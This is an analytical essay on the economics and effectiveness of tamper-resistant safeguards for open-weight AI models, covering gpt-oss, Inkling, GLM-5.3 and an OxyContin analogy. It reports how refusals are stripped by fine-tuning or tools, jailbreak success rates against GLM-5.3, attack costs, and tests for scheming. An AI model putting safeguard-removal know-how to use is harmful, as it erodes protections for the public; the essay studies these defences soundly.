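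Thinking Machines, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in 2025, sells fine-tuning through its Tinker service. Customers use Tinker to retrain a model on their own data, using the company's machines. *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company does not aim to make money from its first model, Inkling, itself. Tinker's customers before Inkling must have been fine-tuning models from other companies.

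Nvidia publishes Nemotron and sells the chips that most AI models run on. Alibaba and Amazon rent out computers. OpenAI makes money from ChatGPT and its closed models, and a programmer who starts with gpt-oss may later pay for ChatGPT or a closed model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC in August 2025 that without gpt-oss the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models.

These companies would lose different amounts if protection drove users away. A customer who leaves GLM for Kimi probably stops paying Z.ai. But a customer who dislikes a protected Inkling can fine-tune Qwen on Tinker, and one who dislikes a protected Nemotron can run DeepSeek on Nvidia's chips, so Thinking Machines and Nvidia still get paid. Suppose protection drives away users who bring in 10 percent of revenue, but the developer keeps four-fifths of that money through its other products. Then *s*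 is 2 percent instead of 10, and the gain the developer needs falls from 11 to 3.

### Negligence claims

Protection might help a developer avoid or win a lawsuit. To win a negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. Some American judges assess reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). On this test, a defendant who skipped a precaution was careless if

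*B* < *PL*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss it would cause. A filter that costs about 1 percent of training and drives away few customers has a small *B*, so a developer would struggle to argue that it was too expensive.

The developer might answer that hardly anyone else filters thoroughly either. Hand had rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had heard the forecast on working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

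The developer has a stronger argument if misusers would have switched to another model had this one been protected. The formula should count only the accidents that the precaution would have prevented, and it would have prevented none if every misuser had switched. The developer can also point out that a criminal deliberately caused the harm. Its licence would help less, because the MIT and Apache licences disclaim liability to the people who accept them, which a stranger injured by a misuser has not done.

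Let *q* be the probability that the developer loses a lawsuit if it publishes without protection, *q*′ the probability if it protects the model, and *J* the size of the judgment. The expected saving is

(*q* − *q*′)*J*

If protection reduces the probability from 2 percent to 1 percent and the judgment would be $200 million, the saving is $2 million. That is too little to justify protection alone when the developer needs 6, although it could help along with other gains. There is little case law from which to estimate *q*, and protection could also create a new risk. A developer that advertised its safeguards as durable might have to explain to a court why someone removed them in an afternoon. (Statutes can add duties of their own, which would change the calculation.)

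### Reputation

A company can earn a reputation for care without building durable safeguards into its weights. When Z.ai announced a two-week delay to GLM-5.3 for safety testing, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly done this before. Wagner took it as a sign that Chinese risk management was becoming more sophisticated. Concordia had written a risk framework with Z.ai, so the praise wasn't entirely disinterested, but Z.ai received it for announcing the delay, before outsiders could examine the weights.

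Casper and colleagues worry that without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. A developer with real protection then has trouble getting credit for it, just as the seller of a sound used car can't charge extra if buyers can't tell it from a bad one.

Casper and colleagues think better safeguards could also help preserve the benefits of open models by avoiding a public backlash. But a backlash would probably hurt all open-weight developers, including careful ones, so each would rather someone else paid to prevent it.

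### Cautious buyers

Some customers do pay for assurance, judging by IBM's efforts to provide it. IBM sells its Granite models to large companies and offers to cover the cost of certain intellectual-property claims against customers who use them. In 2025 it also had Granite certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

Neither assurance has much to do with tampering. A hospital worries that its model will invent a dosage or reveal a patient's records. It doesn't intend to teach the model to make weapons, and it benefits no more than anyone else when a stranger can't do so. The hospital therefore seems to have little reason to pay extra for tamper resistance unless a regulator or insurer asks for it.

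A hospital that fine-tunes a model could benefit from safeguards that survive the process, since ordinary training can weaken them by accident. Hosts like Tinker, which let customers fine-tune models on their servers, have a stronger reason to want such safeguards because they have to watch for hazardous training data. If the model never learned hazardous biology, a customer needs to upload much more data to teach it, which gives the host a better chance of noticing. How much hospitals or hosts would pay for this is unknown.

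### Permission to publish

The largest possible gain is that protection could let a company publish a model that its own policy would otherwise require it to keep private. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues this about new defences in general, saying that each one lets the company open models that were previously too risky.

Let *D* be the most dangerous ability that someone could get out of the model by tampering with it, and let *D*<sub>p</sub> be the most dangerous ability they could get out of a protected version the same way. Let *F* be the most dangerous ability available from existing open-weight models. Suppose the company publishes a model only if the most dangerous ability someone could get by tampering with it doesn't exceed *F*.

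- If *D* ≤ *F*, the company can publish without protection, so protection unlocks nothing.
- If *D*<sub>p</sub> ≤ *F* < *D*, the company can publish only the protected version.
- If *D*<sub>p</sub> > *F*, the company can't publish either version.

Only in the middle case does protection earn the company permission. The gain is then

(1 − *s*)*R* − *c* − *H*

where *H* is still what it would earn by keeping the weights private. With *R* = 100, *c* = 1, *s* = 5 percent and *H* = 50, that comes to 44, far more than it could plausibly save on lawsuits. If *H* is 120, the company does better by keeping the model private whatever its policy allows.

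Permission is therefore most valuable to companies that depend on publishing their models' weights. Z.ai is one such company if its product director is right that it couldn't have entered the American market without open weights. A company like OpenAI, which earns a great deal from private access to its best models, has much less to gain.

### What developers say they have done

Casper and colleagues surveyed ten leading publishers and found that none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI reported testing what happened when it deliberately fine-tuned its model, gpt-oss, for harm. More publishers mentioned curating training data for safety.

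| What the developer wrote about curating data for safety | Model families |
|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite-3.3 |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Phi-4 |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3, Gemma 3 |
| Nothing | DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B, GLM-4.5 |

Casper and colleagues did not judge how well the filtering worked, and the length of a passage is a poor guide to that. Some of the passages concern later safety training rather than the original training text, where filtering seems to help most. Several developers had published separate filter programs for their models, such as Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, but anyone running the model can leave those off.

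At least one other developer followed OpenAI's example on testing in 2026. Before publishing Inkling, Thinking Machines fine-tuned it to comply with harmful requests as a test, but the company did not report using tamper-resistant training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the model's cyber ability in some detail but gives no results for its safeguards, before or after tampering.

### gpt-oss

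OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It had planned to publish them in July, but Altman announced a delay for further safety tests and said the company could not take the weights back once they were published.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology and similar subjects out of the training text by reusing a filter it had built for GPT-4o, which took little extra work. But GPT-4o is a closed model, where other safeguards could catch what the filter missed.

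The company then tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. Wallace and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then made it as capable as they could using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they gave it a programming environment and trained it on hacking puzzles.

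Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the danger level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. The retrained gpt-oss was slightly better than other open-weight models at some biology tasks but did not substantially advance what was available. Most of the competing scores came from models without such retraining, so the comparison, if anything, exaggerated gpt-oss's lead.

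This was a serious test by industry standards. OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than nearly any misuser, and it used reinforcement learning instead of only showing the model harmful examples. The result was also convenient for OpenAI, because it meant the company could publish gpt-oss even if the filter did nothing.

Casper and colleagues take the study as evidence that the filter was ineffective. They suggest that how well filtering works may depend on how a developer does it. The biology test would have been hard for any filter, because a model with a browser can look up what it never learned.

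Many users praised gpt-oss's reasoning and speed, while others complained that it refused harmless requests and knew too few facts. Within days, people had published versions with the refusals removed. The model still became one of the most downloaded open models, so the filter evidently didn't drive most users away. This is weak evidence about *s* for a strong filter, because the filter may have removed too little for anyone to miss, and OpenAI's fame probably helped adoption.

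### Inkling

Thinking Machines published Inkling on 15 July 2026. According to Willison's *Inkling* (2026), the model has 975 billion weights, uses 41 billion of them for each token, and comes with an Apache 2.0 licence. The company said that it was not the strongest model available and offered it as a good starting point for customization. Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning, so it could hardly publish a model that resisted all fine-tuning, and only narrow protection would have suited its business.

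Thinking Machines first tested Inkling itself, measuring its knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its ability to use that knowledge in realistic settings. The company also directly requested harmful content and tried prompts in 17 languages, some with images or sound, alongside harmless prompts that looked similar.

Four outside organizations had early access to the model. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when someone was testing it. Thinking Machines reports that the testers found no ability that would meaningfully raise the risk above that of existing open-weight models.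 Where they looked at safeguards, they found them no weaker than those of existing models. That is a weak standard, because people can easily remove existing models' safeguards.

The company then assumed that its safeguards would fail, stating that refusals cannot be relied on to last in an open-weight model. It fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and were comparable to existing open models.

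As Thinking Machines describes it, this attack was milder than OpenAI's. Training a model to comply reveals what it already knows, but OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to get better at the dangerous tasks, as a well-funded misuser might. Thinking Machines published its conclusions without the scores behind them. Willison found the model card much shorter than usual for an American laboratory, with almost no information about the training data. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the comparison.

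The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk, because equally strong or stronger models in these areas were already free to download. By that reasoning, Inkling didn't need tamper resistance, and the company published it without claiming any.

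Thinking Machines expects this to change as its models approach the frontier. It is interested in filtering biology data because much of the dangerous knowledge in that field is specific findings, such as protocols and conditions, that a model learns from particular documents. It doubts that every dangerous ability comes automatically with greater intelligence. It also points to defensive uses of fine-tuning that broad protection could prevent. For instance, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks content against written rules, and the winning team in a US government cybersecurity contest fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

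The company can also wait and offer a model through Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune the model while the company keeps the weights, monitors use and cuts off anyone who misuses it. Thinking Machines says this keeps most of the benefits of openness. If so, its *H* is fairly high, and it needs protection less than a company that must publish its weights to find customers.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. Its tests had shown that the model was better at cyberattacks than the company expected. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai planned to finish its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards before releasing the weights. Selected security partners had access in the meantime.

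The safeguards were software to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also planned to restrict the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Most of these measures work only while Z.ai runs the model, and fine-tuning can remove the refusal training. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once it was published, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

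So "hardening" did not mean tamper resistance. The delay did give defenders some time to look for flaws before attackers had the weights, but two weeks is a short time to repair widely used software, and some users take months to install a repair. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and it offered to scan more projects for their maintainers. It presented GLM-5.3 as giving small security teams the kind of tool that Anthropic was reserving for selected organizations.

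Z.ai announced on 28 August that the weights were available. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes Z.ai's product director, Li Zixuan, on the two extra weeks of evaluation and an unusual licence. The licence allows nearly any use, including fine-tuning and sale, but very large companies must pass a security review before offering the model as a service. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, explains that the rule applies to hosts whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $10 billion over twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review involves.

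The clause would cover hosts like Amazon and Microsoft, which already have security staff and reasons to behave well. They are an odd group to single out if the aim is to prevent misuse, although a careless host with so many customers could do much harm. They are also the hosts most able to take business from Z.ai, which could find a discretionary review useful in negotiations. The clause doesn't cover private copies, and a criminal running one would ignore it anyway. It also doesn't apply to the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which has an ordinary MIT licence. By noze's count, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times by 2 September.

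Outside tests soon confirmed that GLM-5.3 was unusually capable. In September the US government's CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also ranked it first among open models on an index by the research group Epoch AI, level with closed models from six or seven months earlier. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

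The refusal training was weak even without fine-tuning. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which published the paper, sells Claude and benefits if customers distrust GLM, but the finding is specific and others can check it by downloading the model. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased attackers' abilities, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

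Competitors criticized Z.ai, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, issued a public warning, but publishing a model with weak safeguards apparently didn't hurt demand. The model's Hugging Face page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

### Models ahead of the open frontier

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both compared tampered versions of their models with existing open-weight models. Each concluded that its model, even with the safeguards removed, would add little to what those models could already do, so neither had to show that its safeguards would last. A developer in this position can publish without protection and has no reason under its own policy to add any.

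OpenAI accepted a small increase in biological ability as not "substantial", and Thinking Machines looked for "material" added risk. Neither company put a number on its term, so both left themselves room for judgement. A developer whose model is slightly ahead of its rivals can therefore still publish it unprotected. Protection allows a release that would otherwise be ruled out only when the model is so far ahead that the developer can't honestly call the difference small.

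GLM-5.3 was far ahead of other open models at exploiting software flaws, but not at finding them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws, it scored 84.5 percent in Z.ai's tests, barely above DeepSeek V4 Pro at 83.3. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it completed 105 of 869 tasks on the shorter of two time limits, against 36 for Kimi K3. (Z.ai adjusted the limits for each model's speed.) A comparison with existing open models would therefore have supported publishing GLM-5.3 if it were judged on finding flaws, but counted against publishing it if it were judged on exploiting them.

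Z.ai published it anyway, mainly because of the benefit to defenders. That argument can justify publishing a model no matter how far ahead it is, and it makes protection look like a drawback, since defenders want the abilities that protection would remove. Z.ai might be right that publishing helps defenders more than attackers, but showing this requires evidence that defenders will use the model faster or better. The number of flaws that Z.ai's own models found is evidence only of the benefit to defenders.

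Protecting GLM-5.3 would also have been difficult. Its skill at exploiting software flaws was a by-product of other training, so there was no obvious set of documents to remove, as there is with hazardous biology. Z.ai could have left out the cyber training, but the model would have lost the defensive ability Z.ai was advertising, and ordinary programming training might still have made it somewhat better at attacks. Protection is therefore more likely to earn a developer permission to publish when the hazard is biological. A biology filter costs little, doesn't affect most customers, and might bring *D*<sub>p</sub> below *F*.

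Publishing GLM-5.3 also raised *F* for everyone else. CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June, then found in July that Kimi K3 was better. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3 later scored 54 percent. A model that scored 50 percent would have been 18 points ahead of the open frontier in early August but 4 points behind it by September, when its developer could have published it without protection under the same policy.

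Developers can therefore wait instead of protecting. Suppose a company would earn 100 in a year from an unprotected open release and 50 from private access. If it keeps the model private for a fraction *t* of the year, until another open model catches up, and then publishes it unprotected, it earns

50*t* + 100(1 − *t*) = 100 − 50*t*

If the developer publishes a protected version immediately, with *c* = 1 and *s* = 5 percent, it earns 94. Waiting earns more if *t* is below 0.12, or about six weeks. With a lead of six months, waiting would earn only 75, which is 19 less than publishing the protected version. These figures overstate what waiting earns, because they ignore how quickly a model loses its appeal as newer ones come out. Even so, an open-weight developer whose lead is as short as Kimi K3's was has little reason to pay for protection, while one that was half a year ahead in biology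 could have good reason to.

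## What one protected release does to misuse

A company with a long lead in biology could profit from publishing a protected model, but if the displacement argument is right, the release would prevent no misuse. How much it would prevent depends on a few quantities, and there is some evidence about each.

### Counting the misuse prevented

Let *M* be the number of people who would misuse the model if it came out unprotected, *d* the share of them who switch to another model when it is protected, and *u* the share of the remainder who undo the protection. The number of misusers stopped is then

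*M*(1 − *d*)(1 − *u*)

Someone who tries to break the protection, fails and then downloads a rival counts as having switched.

Suppose 300 people would misuse the model, 90 percent of them switch to an unprotected one, and half of those who stay undo the protection. With these invented figures, the protection stops 300 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 15 people, or 5 percent. Changing one or two of the figures gives the following results.

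| Change to the example | Misusers stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 600 would-be misusers instead of 300 | 30 |
| 90 percent of those who stay undo the protection | 3 |
| Nobody can undo the protection | 30 |
| 50 percent switch instead of 90 | 75 |
| 50 percent switch and nobody can undo the protection | 150 |

Doubling the number of would-be misusers doubles the number stopped, but the share stopped stays at 5 percent. Unbreakable protection would only double the number stopped, because 270 of the 300 would-be misusers have already switched to other models. Mediocre protection on a model with few good substitutes prevents more misuse than perfect protection on a model with many.

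The formula treats all misusers alike, although a few capable people might do most of the harm. Those people are also the most likely to know about other models and be able to break the protection. If the 15 who give up are the least capable of the 300, the protection prevents less than 5 percent of the harm.

The formula also leaves out any change in how much harm the 270 who switch do. If their new model is worse at the task and each does a fifth less harm on average, that is equivalent to stopping another 54 people. But if switching leads them to do about 6 percent more harm on average, it cancels the benefit of stopping the 15.

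### A lead in the hazardous subject

Misusers lose the most by switching to an unprotected model when the protected one is much better at their task. The strongest closed models had such a lead over Kimi K3 at exploiting Chrome flaws, but the lead shrank within weeks, and companies that far ahead generally keep their best weights private.

Most of the open-weight releases examined so far had no such lead. If Inkling had been protected, for example, almost anyone the protection stopped could have used another model and lost little, so *d* would have been close to 1.

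Specialized biological models may have fewer substitutes. A general chatbot can't simply replace Evo 2, for example, a model with 40 billion weights trained on the DNA of more than 128,000 species. It predicts the next letter of a genome much as a language model predicts the next word. In September 2025 researchers used it to design a virus that infects bacteria, and the virus worked in the laboratory.

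Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. But GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such filters slow or deter misusers without blocking them, because people can fine-tune the published model on public data. For a model like this, *d* might be low and *u* high.

### Misusers without skill, or without a preference

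A protected release could also stop people who don't know how to break the protection and don't look for another model. But lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle. Tools like Heretic have already made refusals easy to remove. Teaching a model knowledge that it never learned is harder, since it takes suitable text and a longer training run. But AI agents can increasingly help with the engineering, so more of the remaining barrier is the cost of text and computing.

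It is unknown how many would-be misusers simply take the best-known model. Ordinary models have far more downloads than uncensored ones, but download counts cover all users, not just those who intend misuse. On the tools it monitored, AI Forensics found many people looking for sexual images of real people, so these users have evidently managed to find permissive tools.

Protection that relies on users being too lazy to find another model looks better suited to common, low-effort misuse than to the rare catastrophes that biology filters target. Someone who tries to make an abusive image on impulse may give up after one refusal, but a person planning a biological attack has months of other work to do and is unlikely to give up because the first model was unhelpful.

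### Derivatives that inherit the protection

If other developers build on a protected model, their versions may inherit the protection, and *M* then includes the people who would misuse any of those versions. Their versions seem likely to inherit the biology filter, which survived harmless fine-tuning, but not circuit breaking, which didn't.

A filter in a model with as many derivatives as Qwen would affect people who had never heard of the original developer. It might also lower *d*, because people who use an application built on a derivative may not know which model it runs or how to replace that model.

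Derivatives can spread the removal of protection in the same way. In the example, 30 people stay with the protected model and 15 of them undo its protection. If one of those 15 publishes the result, the other 15 can download it, and the number of misusers stopped falls from 15 to nearly zero. The difficulty that matters most is therefore the one facing the most capable person willing to share the result, who has to remove the protection only once.

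### How long a barrier lasts

The circumvention cost also falls over time. Suppose undoing the protection costs *C* today and becomes *g* times cheaper every year. To keep the cost above a misuser's budget *B* for *n* years, the developer needs

*C* > *B* × *g*<sup>*n*</sup>

The 10,000-step attack on the biology filter used 34 chip-hours, or roughly $200 at about $6 per chip-hour. The filtered models withstood this attack, so fully restoring the knowledge the filter kept out would cost at least that much. The $200 covers only computing, and a misuser would also have to find the training text and pay for any failed attempts.

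The rate *g* is less certain. The hardware cost of a given amount of computing falls by a factor of about 1.4 each year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. If both apply, *g* is 1.4 × 3 = 4.2. The table shows what is needed to keep the cost above $10,000 for three years.

| Yearly fall in cost | Fall over three years | Cost needed today | Compared with $200 |
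|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (hardware only) | 2.7 times | About $27,000 | 137 times |
| 4.2 times (hardware and methods) | 74 times | About $741,000 | 3,700 times |

So undoing the protection today would have to cost more than $700,000 on the faster estimate, and more than a hundred times the $200 floor even on the slower one.

These figures assume that costs keep falling at a steady rate. The faster one also assumes that better methods cut the cost of tampering as quickly as they cut the cost of training. That is doubtful, because Epoch's estimate describes training a model from scratch. Methods of restoring one missing subject could improve more slowly, or someone could discover a trick that suddenly makes them much cheaper.

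The $10,000 budget is arbitrary too. Anyone who can equip a laboratory to make a biological weapon can probably find another $10,000. A barrier that size mostly excludes people who couldn't afford the rest of the project, though it might deter someone who only wanted to explore the idea.

The cost of training an equivalent model also limits how expensive protection can make tampering, because nobody would pay more than that to repair a protected one. Evo 2 cost about $10 million to train. If training costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year, an equivalent would cost about $100,000 after 3.2 years and about $10,000 after 4.8. If only hardware improves, reaching $100,000 would take almost 14 years. The limit may be lower, since a misuser needs only the model's dangerous capabilities.

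A single protected release limits misuse only until the protection becomes easy enough to break or misusers can download an equally capable unprotected model. The unprotected model will usually come first. If it appears after six months, a barrier that could last three years is little more useful than one that lasts six months. Six months would still give software makers time to fix many flaws, but it is a short time to prepare for a new biological threat.

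### Whether larger models are harder to tamper with

All of this starts from a model with about 7 billion weights. Larger models might be much more expensive to tamper with. A simple way to describe the relationship is

*C* = $200 × (*N* / 7 billion)<sup>*k*</sup>

where *N* is the number of weights and *k* determines how quickly the cost rises with size. If *k* is 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to tamper with. That would happen if the attacker needed the same amount of text but paid more to train on each token.

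Tampering with a model with 700 billion weights would then cost $20,000. The cost would drop below $10,000 after about two years if only hardware improved, and after six months at the faster rate. To keep it above $10,000 for three years, *k* would have to be about 1.1 if only hardware improved and 1.8 at the faster rate. For a model with 70 billion weights, *k* would have to be 2.1 and 3.6, respectively.

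Many current models also take less computation to train than their total size suggests. Beam uses less than a twentieth of its weights for each token, so it needs only about three times as much computation per token as the filtered models. The attacker would still need much more memory to hold the whole model.

*k* may be below 1 because larger models learn faster and infer more, so an attacker might need less text to restore what a filter removed.

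But *DETER* (2026) found the opposite for a method that suppresses a subject during the original training. The researchers suppressed medicine, then measured how much fine-tuning on PubMed, a collection of biomedical literature, a model needed to match one trained without filtering. For the same loss of general performance, larger models could be made to require more fine-tuning. Starting the suppression earlier also helped more in larger models.

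If the amount of text needed rises with model size, and each token also takes more compute to train on, *k* could exceed 1. This is encouraging for developers of large models, but nobody has yet shown that the trend continues to models with hundreds of billions of weights. Beyond a certain strength, suppression damaged general performance and added little resistance. Medicine is a much broader subject than biological weapons, and a hospital would have no use for a model that was hard to train on medicine.

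### The reformulation of OxyContin

Economists have measured displacement outside AI, in the case of OxyContin, a pill that releases the opioid painkiller oxycodone over twelve hours. People who misused it often crushed it to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the original pill and replaced it with one that was hard to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed the pill as prescribed got the same pain relief at the same price. The protection against tampering was narrow, and misusers could switch to heroin.

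The protection did reduce misuse of the product itself. In a national survey, reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014. To find out what happened to heroin deaths, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. The rate before the change ranged from 0.26 percent of people in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. Their basic equation was

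*Y*<sub>*it*</sub> = *α*<sub>*i*</sub> + *γ*<sub>*t*</sub> + *δ*<sub>*t*</sub>*O*<sub>*i*</sub> + *ε*<sub>*it*</sub>

where *Y*<sub>*it*</sub> is the number of deaths per 100,000 people in state *i* and year *t*, and *O*<sub>*i*</sub> is the state's rate of OxyContin misuse before the change. The term *α*<sub>*i*</sub> accounts for lasting differences between states, *γ*<sub>*t*</sub> accounts for changes that affected the whole country, and *ε*<sub>*it*</sub> is whatever the rest leaves unexplained. The important term is *δ*<sub>*t*</sub>, which gives the additional deaths in a given year for each percentage point of earlier misuse.

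For heroin deaths, *δ*<sub>*t*</sub> was close to zero in every year before the change and then rose sharply. By 2013, each percentage point of earlier misuse went with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people and a fall of 0.8 percentage points in OxyContin misuse. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3.1 additional heroin deaths per 100,000 for each point of misuse that the new pill removed. (A full percentage point is more than the entire difference between Illinois and Rhode Island.)

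The national heroin death rate rose 101 percent between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimated that it would have risen only 21 percent without the new OxyContin pill, which would make the pill responsible for as much as 80 percent of the increase. That estimate depends on predicting what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed.

They found no net reduction in overdose deaths, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest change in either direction. The result for heroin held when they left out Florida, which was closing clinics that sold opioids freely at about the same time. Earlier misuse of OxyContin predicted the increase in heroin deaths, but earlier misuse of painkillers in general did not.

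In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) searched monthly data from 2009 to 2011 for the point when each trend most likely changed. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began climbing in September. Shipments of the seven other opioids they checked showed no significant downward change in trend at that time.

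Evans and colleagues then divided the states into four groups by how much oxycodone they had received and how available heroin seemed to be, judging by earlier heroin deaths. Combined deaths from opioids and heroin did not fall in states where both were high. The combined death rate grew more slowly after the change in states where oxycodone was common but heroin was scarce. Nationally, they could not rule out that one additional heroin death had replaced each opioid death prevented.

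The difference between the groups is the most useful result for the displacement argument. The same pill seems to have saved lives in some places and not in others, depending on how easily people could get a substitute. In the formula's terms, *d* was higher where heroin was easier to buy.

Some people defeated the protection instead of switching. Of 88 people entering treatment who had used both versions, 30 had found a way to keep snorting or injecting the new pill, 38 had changed to swallowing it, and 20 had only ever swallowed it. Crush resistance doesn't stop people from swallowing too many pills, much as a biology filter doesn't stop a misuser from pasting papers into a prompt.

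The longer-term results were worse. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) extended the comparison between states to 2017. States with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 later had larger increases in deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine, and their total overdose rates rose. Powell and Pacula concluded that the new pill had helped illegal drug markets grow and change, which harmed more people than the original switch to heroin had.

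Not everyone accepts that the pill was the cause. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the causal evidence as limited and mixed, and cites studies that put the start of the move to heroin before 2010. A slow increase had begun by then, but that doesn't explain why deaths rose so abruptly in autumn 2010, or why they rose most where OxyContin misuse had been common.

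### Where the likeness to AI fails

Many OxyContin users were addicted, which made quitting extremely hard. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 users in which only 3 percent said they had responded by stopping drug use altogether. People who want a model to write malware don't suffer withdrawal, so more of them might give up. In this respect, the OxyContin results probably overstate how many people would switch to another AI model.

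In other respects, the OxyContin case understates how easily people could switch to an unprotected model. Purdue was the only legal maker of OxyContin and withdrew the old version everywhere, so users soon ran out of it. Unprotected AI models remain available indefinitely, which let people return to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Heroin also costs money, is illegal and requires a dealer, while GLM is a free and legal download. If switching to heroin erased most of the benefit of the new OxyContin, switching to another model on the same website could even more easily erase the benefit of a protected release.

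A person who restores a model's missing knowledge can give the result to everyone, whereas a person who defeats a crush-resistant pill gets one dose and has to start again with the next pill.

The increase in harm may be the result least likely to carry over to AI models. Heroin is more likely to kill its users than OxyContin is, so even a little switching could cause many deaths. But a misuser who switches from a protected model usually gets one that is no better at the task and may be worse. Switching could still do harm if the new model had weaker refusals on other subjects, or if demand from misusers encouraged people to make and share more dangerous derivatives. There is no evidence yet that a protected release has had either effect.

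The OxyContin estimates therefore can't be used as a value of *d* for an AI model. They show that protection can work as designed on the product it covers but still achieve little overall, and that the outcome depends heavily on the substitutes.

### What other developers and regulators could learn

A protected release that stopped hardly any misusers could still influence other developers. The biology filter has worked on models with 6.9 billion weights, but a company training a model fifty times as large may reasonably doubt that it will work at that size. A successful release of a model that large would remove much of the doubt, provided the developer published enough for others to learn from. Other companies learned little from OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss because OpenAI gave so few details.

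A useful demonstration would show what the filter removed and how much it cost, how well the model performed on ordinary work, and how long the model withstood attacks by outsiders. The company could also train two smaller models, one with the filter and one without, and publish the comparison without releasing a dangerous frontier model.

Sales figures from the first protected release would also be valuable, because *s*, the share of revenue that protection drives away, is the hardest quantity to predict in the inequality *b* > *c* + *sR*. Suppose a second developer expects a gain of *b* = 6 from protection, with *R* = 100 and *c* = 1, and thinks *s* is equally likely to be 2 or 20 percent. Its expected cost is 1 + 11 = 12, so it leaves the protection out. If sales of the first release show that *s* is about 2 percent, the cost falls to 3 and protection becomes worthwhile. If they show that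 *s* is 20 percent, the second developer avoids an expensive mistake. In both cases the first developer bears the risk and its competitor gets the information for free.

Safety practices have already spread like this among open-weight developers. Thinking Machines credited OpenAI's framework when it explained the fine-tuning tests it ran on Inkling. It also credited Anthropic, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute for work on data filtering. However, for Inkling it adopted a test that helped justify an unprotected release.

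Even a small influence on other developers could matter more than the direct effect. Suppose protection by all the leading publishers would stop 150 more of the 300 misusers than the lone release does. If the lone release makes such protection 10 percentage points more likely, it would stop another 15 people on average, as many as in the original example. These figures are invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the 10-point increase.

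The new OxyContin, the first drug whose label could claim that it deterred abuse, had a large influence on drug companies and governments. By September 2014, companies had 129 abuse-deterrent products in development, according to Evans and colleagues. The US Food and Drug Administration encouraged the work, five states required insurers to cover such drugs, and legislators in fifteen others proposed similar laws. Much of this happened before economists had established how the new OxyContin had affected heroin deaths.

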